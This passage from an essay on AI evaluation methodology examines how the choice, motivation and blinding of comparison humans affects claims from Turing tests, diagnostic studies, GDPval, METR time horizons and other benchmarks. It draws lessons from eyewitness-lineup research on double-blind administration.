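A few such people can change the result of a test. Suppose an AI wins 40% of its games against people who are making an effort. If one comparison human in five makes so little effort that judges always take them for the machine, the AI's overall win rate will be 52%. Evaluators could exclude such people with a rule set in advance, such as a minimum number of replies. They should not drop everyone whom judges took for a machine, because that would select the humans by the outcome the test measures.

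The scoring method determines how much the AI gains when judges misidentify the human. At the Royal Society, judges rated each hidden party separately and could say they were unsure. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, scored 33% when Warwick and Shah counted only the judges who failed to identify it as a machine. The score rises to 45% if they also count the cases in which judges misidentified the human. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* adds that a mistake about the human might affect the judge's verdict on the machine. When judges have to name exactly one party as the human, as in Jones and Bergen's studies, mistaking the human for a machine always means naming the machine as the human.

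In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, the philosopher of computing Robin Hill finds that the large literature on the test has neglected the hidden human's instructions. Hill asks whether this person may lie, refuse to answer or sulk, and whether they can win or lose. Turing thought the human's best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but Hill doubts that detached, truthful answers would help the judge much.

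Giving people a reason to win can mean that the AI has to match a performance of normality. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the contest leads people to behave as they think a normal person should, rather than as they normally would. Kabbach also argues that the test makes sense only if judges and participants share roughly the same idea of what is normal, which nobody can guarantee in an open-ended conversation.

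The instructions given to the comparison humans should therefore depend on the claim being tested. To test whether people could detect an AI in everyday chat, an evaluator should ask the humans to chat as they usually do. To test whether an AI can beat people at proving they are human, the evaluator should ask them to try hard, and perhaps offer a bonus for winning. None of the tests described here varied only the humans' motivation, so the size of its effect is unknown.

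### Human, machine and "pseudo human" speech

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that hold spoken conversations. They recorded 28 people talking to the systems, and collected conversations between two people from new recordings and existing archives. They also made "pseudo human" dialogues, in which text-to-speech software read scripts aloud. Some scripts were slightly altered real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others.

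In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human or a machine. They called the human speakers human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, and called the nine systems human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They called the pseudo-human dialogues, which were scripted and also used artificial voices, human more often than most of the systems but less often than real people. Li and colleagues conclude from this that an artificial voice is only part of the systems' problem.

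That comparison is imperfect because both voices in a pseudo-human dialogue are synthetic, whereas a real person leads every conversation with any of the nine systems. The scripts also came from two sources.

Li and colleagues removed many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems cannot do this, and those in which one person did most of the talking. They also removed machine conversations in which the system revealed what it was, then evened out the pauses and the volume. Uneven volume is an irrelevant cue, but interruptions are part of how people talk, and an AI that says it is an AI has failed in the most obvious way. Removing conversations with either of these cues should have helped the machines. They failed anyway, which makes the failure more convincing. If they had passed, these removals would have cast doubt on the result.

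The difference between 87% and 70% shows how much the human standard can vary within one study. In the model, a listener says "human" whenever the impression of humanness is strong enough. If listeners call a system human 31% of the time and the human speakers 70% of the time, the humans score about 1.0 standard deviation higher, and listeners would judge the system more human in about 24% of direct comparisons. Against humans with a rate of 87%, that would fall to about 13%. These results are only illustrative because they combine figures from different languages. As in Jones and Bergen's studies, the listeners changed along with the speakers, since people judged recordings in the language they had chosen.

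In this study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such pattern in text. Perhaps regular users learn to recognise the rhythm of a synthetic voice, a cue that written conversations don't have.

### Choosing which creative works to compare

In tests of art and writing, the evaluator selects particular works as well as particular people. For example, in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) took most of the AI images from those OpenAI had posted on social media to show its image generator DALL-E 2, which were presumably among the system's best. For each image in the paired test, she then looked for a human work with a similar subject and style. DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, so the study's accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems.

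The judges were 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science. They identified the AI image 75% of the time when they saw it beside one made by a human, but they were right 46% of the time when they saw single images and judged whether AI had made them. Gajewska suggests that the pairs were easier because the judges could compare the images directly.

That may be true, but the two tests used different images, and only a few of them. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 93% across the five pairs and from 22% to 67% across the three single images. Swapping one or two images could have changed either average considerably. The easiest pair set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* against an AI version of it. Anyone who recognised this famous painting could choose correctly without noticing any signs of AI generation.

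A 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink, which Gajewska summarises, varied how the AI's poems were selected. The researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, continue poems from their opening lines, then used either a random continuation or the best of several. Readers could not reliably tell the AI's poems from human ones when the researchers had picked the best, so that result reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

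Whether professional writers are harder for an AI to beat than amateurs may depend on the question judges are asked. If judges are asked which piece is better, they will probably choose the AI's less often against professionals. If they are asked which piece a human wrote, they could choose the AI's more often against professionals, because judges in the text-based tests took formality and perfect grammar as signs of AI. A copywriter's clean prose might look more machine-like than a crowdworker's hurried paragraph. An evaluator could test this by comparing the same randomly chosen AI pieces with random work from both groups, and asking separate judges each question.

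## Choosing the humans when the question is how well an AI performs

Comparison humans have to fit the claim in a test of job performance too. If the claim is that an AI is "as good as a practising radiologist", the humans need a radiologist's training and usual tools, such as the patient's earlier scans, as well as the usual time, pay and reasons to be careful.

If evaluators recruit whoever is available, such as students or crowdworkers, they learn only how the AI compares with those people. A less obvious mistake is to make people work the way the AI does. An evaluator might give radiologists only a written description of each scan because the AI can't process images. This resembles matching lineup fillers to the suspect. The conditions are equal, but no practising radiologist works that way, so the comparison measures only how well each reasons from written descriptions.

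### How a baseline becomes too weak or too strong

A baseline is too weak if it is lower than the score that the people named in the claim would get under their normal conditions, which makes the AI look better than it is. A baseline above that score is too strong and makes the AI look worse than it is. The table gives invented figures for an AI that reads 78% of scans correctly.

| Who provides the baseline | Human score | AI's lead in points | Baseline |
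|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists with their usual tools, time and pay | 82% | −4 | Fits the claim |
| Crowdworkers after a short tutorial | 55% | +23 | Too weak |
| Radiologists without the patients' earlier scans | 75% | +3 | Too weak |
| Radiologists hurrying through the test for a flat fee | 77% | +1 | Too weak |
| Radiologists reading scans outside their specialty | 74% | +4 | Too weak |
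| Only the radiologists who finished the test | 86% | −8 | Too strong |
| The best of five radiologists | 89% | −11 | Too strong |

The figure for people who finished assumes that 20 radiologists started and the five who gave up would have averaged 70%. Dropouts can also lower a baseline, for example if the most skilled radiologists are the busiest and leave early.

The last row assumes that radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the best of five would score about 7 points above average. That would be the right standard for a claim about the best radiologist in a small department. By contrast, giving the AI several attempts makes it look better. An AI that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, so comparing its best attempt with one attempt by an average person would greatly overstate its relative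 performance. The evaluator should give both sides the same number of attempts, or the number each would make in practice.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI could then order tests and question a language model that had the case file, before committing to a diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one.

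Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when it combined the conclusions of several simulated panels. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9%.

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, seventeen in primary care and four in hospitals. In practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The researchers also told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. The rule was reasonable, since the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up or ask a colleague.

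How much time and effort the doctors spent may also have affected the results. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

All these choices make the baseline too weak to support a claim about what doctors can do for a patient with a rare disease. Using different cases for the AI systems and the doctors, however, slightly narrowed the gap between them. The main accuracy figures for the AI systems cover all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, on which the AI systems tended to do better.

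Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they ask whether evaluators should compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The choice could change the result a great deal. If five doctors each had a 20% chance of finding the diagnosis, and their successes were independent, at least one of them would find it 67% of the time. A real team of generalists would do worse, because the same cases are hard for all of them and the team must also recognise the right answer when somebody suggests it. But on a team with specialists, the individual chances might be much higher than 20%.

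The most accurate doctor scored 41%, still far below MAI-DxO. Even that score probably overstates the doctor's skill, because each doctor completed about 36 cases. If all 21 doctors had been equally skilled, chance variation would still have given the highest scorer about 33%.

The paper also words its claim in different ways. The abstract compares MAI-DxO with "generalist physicians", which fits the people tested. The introduction describes the system as "surpassing experienced physicians by 4x on accuracy", and many readers would take that to include specialists. To test the broader claim, the researchers could have used unpublished cases and let the doctors consult reference works and refer patients to specialists.

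### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The human baseline in OpenAI's GDPval is probably too strong for claims about typical workers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An experienced professional based each task on their own work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI's, with neither labeled. The best AI system tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

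The professionals averaged 14 years of experience. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied, after a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Every task then went through at least three human reviews, with revisions in between. A typical member of the same occupation, seeing the request for the first time, would probably have produced weaker work.

The normal model of win rates used earlier for Turing tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the experts' work was half a standard deviation better than typical professional work, a 47.6% success rate against them would correspond to about 62% against typical professionals. If it was one standard deviation better, the rate would be 74%. These estimates ignore ties.

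Counting ties in the AI's favor makes it look better. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would match or beat the other 55% of the time, so an AI that scores 50% on this measure is still slightly worse than the professionals. The task instructions may also help the AI, because they contain context that a worker often has to find out. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse. The professionals it was compared with had presumably known the full context, as an employee often would.

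The 47.6% figure dates from October 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems. There may be no updated figure for the newest ones. In an October 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for the model.

The Remote Labor Index has a baseline that fits a claim about replacing freelancers almost by definition. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos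 5.2* (November 2026).

In October 2025, the best AI results were 47.6% on one test and 2.5% on the other, although both tests compared AI with paid professionals. Differences in the tasks probably explain more of that gap than differences in the people. Supporting a claim about how well AI does a job therefore requires tasks that represent the job, as well as the right comparison humans.

### People's working time as a measure of AI

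The evaluation organisation METR uses comparison humans to measure how long a task is. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then estimated each AI system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

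If the people timed are slower than those who would normally do the work, the AI's horizon comes out too long. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a way to predict human times from AI results, notes that METR's participants knew the field but had no context for the particular task. Suppose a job takes such a person ten hours and an employee who already knows the code two hours. An AI that completes jobs like this half the time has a ten-hour horizon when measured against newcomers, but a two-hour horizon against employees.

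Dropouts can cause the opposite error. If the slowest people give up and the evaluator times only those who finish, the average time will be too short, and so will the estimate of the AI's horizon.

An error that affects all tasks equally changes the level of the horizon but not its trend. If newcomers always take five times as long as employees, switching to employees would divide every horizon by five and leave the doubling time the same. METR now puts that doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a fivefold error is equivalent to a little over eight months of progress. That is a large error in an estimate of what AI can do today, but it matters much less for estimating how fast AI is improving.

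Even accurate human times are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

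### What a group of 12 can show

Even when a comparison group suits the claim being tested, it may be too small. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on abilities such as judging their own confidence and working out what other people believe. For comparison, they recruited 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students, who answered 153 of the benchmark's 14,381 questions. The engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8, which the researchers describe as surpassing the human averages.

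The model's lead over the engineers is 0.1 points, far less than the uncertainty in an average from 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for an average is

average ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of people, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is 2.20 for a group of 12. The table shows the result for the engineers under three assumptions about how much individual scores vary.

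| Assumed standard deviation | 95% interval for the engineers' average | People needed for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63.5 to 69.9 | 27 |
| 10 points | 60.3 to 73.1 | 99 |
| 15 points | 57.2 to 76.2 | 219 |

Differences between groups are even less certain. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the engineers' four-point lead over the high-school students runs from −4.5 to 12.5. An evaluator would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points. Pass-or-fail results can be just as imprecise. If eight of 12 people complete a task, the exact interval for the success rate is 35% to 90%.

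These intervals account only for chance in who took part, and other choices in the study could have moved the human averages by more than 0.1 points. Each participant received a flat $70 for up to five hours' work, so they had little financial reason to try hard, which may have lowered the scores. The researchers also removed and replaced five people who had answered too quickly or irregularly, which probably raised the scores. Three of the five were high-school students. If those three had averaged 35 points, including them would have lowered the high-school average from 62.7 to 57.2. Excluding them is reasonable if the claim is about students who make an effort.

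The human scores also assume perfect results on two of the abilities. Three people in a pilot study answered every question on these correctly, so the researchers gave every group 100% without testing the 36 participants on them. The benchmark's overall score is the average of four areas. If the human scores are calculated the same way, the two abilities make up an eighth and a sixteenth of the total, and together account for 18.75 of the engineers' 66.7 points. Assuming 95% instead would lower each group's score by about 0.9 points, nine times the best model's lead over the engineers.

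A larger sample would help here, but it would not have fixed Microsoft's diagnostic study. If the 21 doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on their average would be about 4.6 points, far smaller than the 60-point gap. Testing another 200 generalists without reference works would only measure more precisely how well generalists do without them.

### What evaluators should report

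Readers can judge whether a baseline fits a claim only if the evaluator describes the baseline. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies. The table summarises the standard's requirements for baselines.

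| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number and qualifications, including their field if they are experts | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, and the time people actually spent on a typical question |
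| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Supporting details, and the main uncertainties in the alternative |

An invented example in the standard shows what a good report might contain. Fifteen experts with PhDs get eight hours, internet access without AI tools, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores. They average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them score 71.2% on questions in their main field and 58.3% on questions outside it. Whether an AI scoring 65% outperformed the microbiologists would therefore depend on which questions the evaluator used.

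McCaslin and colleagues warn that a baseline from people with too little time, equipment or motivation could make a model seem more dangerous than it is. But a baseline that is too strong may be the worse error in a safety test, because it could make a dangerous model look unremarkable.

The standard covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. An evaluator could earn full credit for honestly describing a poor baseline, but readers could at least see the problem. Many current reports don't disclose enough for that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

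Randomised trials that assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results also need comparison humans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. Under these guidelines, researchers should define the population they want to learn about, including whether its members are novices or experts and how much they know about AI. They should also state which people, tasks and settings their conclusions cover. The threats listed in the paper include convenience samples, dropouts, and people in the group without AI who use it anyway.

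Secret AI use by participants makes a human baseline too high. If unaided people score 60%, an AI scores 80%, and a quarter of the participants copy the AI's answers, the baseline rises to 65%. The guidelines also note that many definitions of dangerous capability refer to human performance without specifying whether the humans can use AI. As more professionals use AI every day, "a practising radiologist" may come to mean a radiologist with an AI assistant.

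The guidelines set a *p*-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect then requires about 70% more participants.

A trial of this kind can show whether people do better with AI, unlike a contest between an AI and a person working alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers too often treat who wins that contest as the only question worth asking. They would keep such contests for quick screening and test human–AI teams before deployment. A hospital that plans to give its doctors an AI system would learn more by comparing doctors working with and without it.

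### When a low baseline is the right one

A baseline that looks weak can be the right one if it represents the people who would do the task. If a company pays crowdworkers to label its images, those crowdworkers are the right comparison for an AI that would take over the labelling, and professors would be too strong. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI could help a novice do something dangerous needs to know what novices can do without it.

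The evaluator should name this population before collecting any scores. Otherwise, a developer whose system beat a weak group could decide afterwards that this group was the right comparison.

Nori and colleagues make a version of this argument for their study, suggesting that the results point to possible accuracy gains for clinicians in remote or poorly resourced places. A patient there may have no specialist to see, so the alternative to the AI could be a generalist working alone.

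The doctors in the study fit that claim in their training, but less well in other respects. They practised in the United States or the United Kingdom and could not look anything up, while a rural doctor with a phone usually can. The cases were unusually hard, and all the patients were ill, so the study could not show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. For the version that reached 80% accuracy, visits and tests cost about $2,400 per case at American prices, and a small clinic might not be able to offer those tests. To support the claim about remote clinics, researchers would need to test generalists who work in them, with their usual references and equipment, on the kinds of patients they normally see.

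## Keeping administrators, participants and judges from knowing which is the AI

Someone who knows which participant is the AI can spoil a test by giving that away, even when the comparison group is well chosen. Police lineups have the same weakness, because the detective who found the suspect often shows the lineup to the eyewitness. Psychologists call this a single-blind lineup, since only the eyewitness doesn't know at the start who the suspect is. In a double-blind lineup, the administrator doesn't know either.

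*Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023) describes a 2019 Detroit lineup with this problem. Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who co-wrote several of the main studies of the problem, prepared the report for a lawsuit against the city. Face-recognition software had matched a badly lit image of a thief to Robert Williams's expired driving-licence photograph. A detective then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had seen only a video of the theft. A second detective, who knew which photograph was Williams's, stayed in the room, and after seven minutes the contractor picked Williams's photograph. It is now impossible to tell whether the second detective's presence made a difference. Kovera advises that nobody in the room should know who the suspect is, including people who are only watching.

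### How an administrator steers an eyewitness

If an eyewitness is torn between numbers two and three, an administrator who knows that number two is the suspect can sway the choice by asking what looks familiar about number two. The eyewitness will study that face again and may find enough of a likeness to pick it. Kovera and Andrew Evelo gave this example in a 2017 review, which Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures* summarises. In another example, the administrator tells the eyewitness to take their time when the eyewitness pauses at the suspect, but to be sure to look at all the photographs when the eyewitness pauses at a filler. The administrator can also sway the choice by smiling or leaning forward.

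Most of these remarks give the suspect away only because the administrator makes them about some photographs and not others, often without noticing.

An administrator can also reveal that the police think they have the culprit without hinting at which of the six faces is the suspect's. This encourages the eyewitness to pick someone. Hinting at which face is the suspect's is worse, because it also steers the eyewitness toward that face.

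### Experiments with informed administrators

Phillips, McAuliff and colleagues (1999), in *Double-blind photoarray administration as a safeguard against investigator bias*, staged a live crime with two culprits in front of 50 eyewitnesses. Another 50 people acted as administrators, each showing one eyewitness two sets of photographs, one for each culprit but neither containing him or her. The experimenter told the administrator who the suspect was for only one of the sets. Some administrators showed the photographs all at once and others one at a time, and some had an observer in the room. Knowing who the suspect was had a biasing effect only when the administrator showed the photographs one at a time with an observer present.

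Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 pairs of administrators and eyewitnesses. They varied whether the administrator knew who the suspect was, whether the culprit was present, whether the photographs appeared all at once, and whether the instructions pushed the eyewitness to choose. The administrator's knowledge had its largest effect when the photographs appeared all at once and the instructions were biased, with eyewitnesses picking the suspect more often if the administrator knew who it was. With biased instructions, eyewitnesses with informed administrators also picked fillers less often, while the share who picked nobody did not change significantly. This suggests that informed administrators mostly shifted eyewitnesses from fillers to the suspect.

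The ratio of correct to mistaken identifications of the suspect was twice as high in the double-blind lineups as in the single-blind ones. Kovera reports that the 2017 review, which combined the available studies, reached the same general conclusion. Informed administrators made eyewitnesses more likely to identify the suspect, guilty or innocent. Some of the increase came from eyewitnesses who first chose a filler and then changed their minds.

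Administrators and eyewitnesses do not seem to notice this influence. In Greathouse and Kovera's experiment, eyewitnesses whose administrators knew who the suspect was reported no more pressure than the others, and those administrators did not report applying any more. Phillips and colleagues also found no difference in how much pressure eyewitnesses felt. Asking staff after a test whether they hinted at which participant was the AI is therefore a poor check.

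Canter, Hammond and Youngs (2013), in *Cognitive Bias in Line-Up Identifications*, removed memory from the experiment. They used the 12 photographs that police had shown to a key witness in the Lockerbie bombing investigation, and asked 240 members of the public to pick the man convicted of the bombing. Six experimenters each recruited two administrators and told only one of the two which photograph showed the convicted man. Each administrator questioned 20 people.

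With uninformed administrators, 10.8% of people picked the convicted man, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing. With informed administrators, people picked him more than twice as often. Since both groups saw the same photographs, something the administrators did probably caused the difference. Having 240 participants makes the result look more certain than it is, because each condition had only six administrators and one or two of them could have given strong hints.

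Of the three experiments, this one may be the closest to a Turing test, because its participants, like Turing test judges, had no memory of a culprit to weigh against a hint. Judges may therefore be easier to influence than eyewitnesses, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why extra correct choices can be worthless

Informed administrators also get more identifications of guilty suspects, which looks like a benefit. In the table's invented example, an informed administrator persuades half of the witnesses who would have picked a filler to pick the suspect instead.

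| Administrator | Guilty suspect: suspect / filler / nobody | Innocent suspect: suspect / filler / nobody | Chance that a chosen suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the suspect | 45% / 24% / 31% | 8% / 40% / 52% | 85% |
| Knows the suspect | 57% / 12% / 31% | 28% / 20% / 52% | 67% |

The last column assumes that half of all suspects are guilty. Correct identifications rise by 12 percentage points, but mistaken ones rise by 20. Mistaken identifications rise more because eyewitnesses who can't find the culprit pick fillers more often, which gives the administrator more people to steer toward the suspect. An identification of the suspect therefore becomes weaker evidence of guilt. An administrator who pointed at the suspect could get an identification every time, but the police would learn nothing from it about whether the suspect was guilty.

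The police also count the same evidence twice. They had reasons to suspect this person before the lineup, and those reasons shaped the detective's hints. When the eyewitness follows the hints, the police mistake the identification for independent support, though it came from the detective's own suspicion.

Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reforms*, argued against counting correct identifications produced by suggestion as successes, or blaming reforms for losing them. Clark (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, replied that researchers and policymakers had not taken the loss of correct identifications seriously enough.

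Clark's *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform* describes an experiment that makes the dispute harder to settle. Clark and several co-workers trained administrators to get identifications of the suspect. If the eyewitness mentioned the suspect, the administrator treated it as an identification and stopped. If the eyewitness tentatively mentioned a filler, the administrator asked whether they meant that the filler was the culprit or only looked similar. If the eyewitness said little, the administrator told them to take their time or asked whether anyone looked more like the culprit than the others did.

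With this script, correct identifications rose from 36% to 78% and mistaken identifications of the innocent suspect rose from 14% to 36%. Among eyewitnesses who would otherwise not have identified the suspect, the script changed the choices of about 66% (42 out of 64) when the suspect was guilty, but only about 26% (22 out of 86) when the suspect was innocent. If the script had steered eyewitnesses regardless of what they remembered, it would have changed both groups' choices about equally. Some of the extra correct identifications therefore probably came from real memories that the eyewitnesses would otherwise have been too cautious to act on.

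Discriminability rose as well, from 0.72 to 1.13 on the usual scale. But each identification became slightly weaker evidence of guilt. Assuming half of all suspects are guilty, the chance that an identified suspect was guilty fell from 72% to 68%.

Wells and his co-authors are right about choices that come only from a hint, but an eyewitness's extra correct choices may not all come from hints. Double-blind lineups could keep some of the benefit, because an administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is can still encourage a hesitant eyewitness to take their time, as long as the encouragement applies to every photograph.

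### Effects on confidence and records

An administrator can also distort an eyewitness's account after the eyewitness has chosen. In experiments described in In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator*, eyewitnesses who heard a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" became more confident in their choice. They also reported a clearer memory, a better view of the culprit and closer attention during the crime. Negative feedback had a weaker, opposite effect.

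The remark comes after the eyewitness has chosen, but it can still affect how a jury judges the choice. According to Kovera, jurors rely heavily on confidence, and an eyewitness who hesitated and chose wrongly may sound certain in court. Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy only if someone records it before any feedback. An administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is can't confirm the choice, but the eyewitness may learn later that the police have charged the person they picked, which has much the same effect. The eyewitness therefore has to state their confidence straight after choosing.

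Knowing the suspect's identity also changes what administrators write down. In *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes*, Berry and Rodriguez (2019) had 488 students show a lineup to an actor playing the eyewitness. The actor followed a script, picking either the suspect or a filler with high or low confidence, so any difference between the records must have come from the students.

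Students who knew who the suspect was recorded 25% fewer identifications when the actor picked a filler than when the actor picked the suspect. Students who didn't know showed no such difference, and they wrote more about the actor's confidence and reasons. When informed students did describe the actor's confidence, independent readers of their notes thought the actor was more confident about the suspect than about a filler.

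In studies of real lineups, any officers who knew which person was the suspect may have failed to record some witnesses' choices of fillers, so the true rate of these mistakes could be higher than reported.

In a Turing test, the nearest equivalent is an unclear verdict, such as "the left one, I suppose, but they both seem odd". Suppose 50 of 500 verdicts are unclear, and a neutral coder would count 25 of them as choosing the AI as the human. A coder who knows which participant was the AI and hopes it will pass might count 40. Those 15 extra verdicts alone would raise the AI's win rate by three percentage points. Requiring judges to click on one participant avoids the problem.

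### How strong the lineup evidence is

Less direct evidence supports double-blind lineups than their reputation suggests. Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, attribute that reputation mainly to the long history of blind testing in other fields. Kovera and Evelo called double-blind administration the least studied of the lineup reforms.

The experiments also give conflicting results about when an administrator's knowledge matters. Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017), in *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, found an effect only when the delay was long and all the photographs were shown at once.

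| Experiment | How the photographs appeared when knowledge mattered most | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | One at a time | An observer in the room |
| Greathouse and Kovera | All at once | Instructions that pushed the eyewitness to choose |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | All at once | A long delay after the crime |

One possible explanation is that hints work best on people who are willing to guess. This would fit the results for the biased instructions and the long delay, but it doesn't explain why showing the photographs one at a time increased the effect in one experiment and reduced it in the other two.

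Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. Clark points out that each combination of conditions in Greathouse and Kovera's experiment had only 14 to 16 people. Lindsay and Mah (2021) calculate in *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples* that a study needs 214 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken identifications from 10% to 20%. Palumbo (2018) repeated the 2017 design in an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Administrator Knowledge on Eyewitness Decision-Making and Confidence Assessment*, and found no difference in confidence between single-blind and double-blind lineups, but that study was also too small to settle the question.

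Most administrators in these experiments had never run a lineup, and Clark notes that they may want the eyewitness to pick the suspect but not know how to make that happen. An experienced detective might have a larger effect.

Blinding doesn't prevent every kind of influence. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021), eyewitnesses viewed a lineup without the culprit and were told that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. The administrator, who was working with the researchers, then made remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2". These remarks influenced both choices and confidence in two experiments, one with 77 people who had to choose somebody and one with 238 who could decline.

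An administrator who doesn't know which lineup member is the suspect would make such remarks about fillers as well. That adds noise and may encourage mistakes, but it doesn't bias those mistakes toward the suspect. Saying nothing would be safer still. Wells and colleagues report that as early as 1967, a checklist in Clark County, Nevada, told officers to limit conversation with eyewitnesses to "only indispensable direction".

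In 2021 Kovera and Evelo warned against assuming that results from online lineup experiments apply to a real lineup, where a motivated officer talks to the eyewitness. Psychologists had begun to use ROC curves, which need large samples, and were collecting those samples online. In these experiments a computer shows the lineup, so no administrator is there to influence the participant.

Lindsay and Mah agreed with that warning but defended ROC curves and similar measures, because simpler ones can mislead. They suggested studying live interaction over video calls and sharing the work among many laboratories. They also took up Kovera and Evelo's briefly mentioned idea of having a computer run real lineups, to make them more like the online experiments. Small police forces might find that difficult, and some officers believe they can help eyewitnesses identify guilty suspects without putting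 innocent ones at much greater risk.

I think the evidence shows that administrators who know which person is the suspect can steer eyewitnesses, but not by how much in a typical lineup. We don't need to know the size of the effect to justify blinding, because blinding is usually easy. Even Clark, who doubts that it has been shown to improve accuracy, calls it a reasonable way to keep police expectations from influencing witnesses. He worries that courts will trust double-blind lineups too much, since a jury that hears the procedure was blind may overlook its other faults. Readers of a blinded AI evaluation could make the same mistake.

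### The 2020 recommendations

A panel of six researchers appointed by the American Psychology-Law Society made nine recommendations in 2020, and the society adopted them as policy. Four repeat its advice from 1998:

- Choose fillers who do not make the suspect stand out.
- Tell the eyewitness that the culprit may not be there.
- Use a double-blind procedure.
- Record the eyewitness's confidence.

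The other five are newer:

- Interview the eyewitness before the lineup.
- Have evidence against a suspect before putting them in a lineup.
- Record the whole procedure on video.
- Avoid showing the same suspect to the same eyewitness twice.
- Avoid showing the eyewitness a single person, and follow better procedures when there is no alternative.

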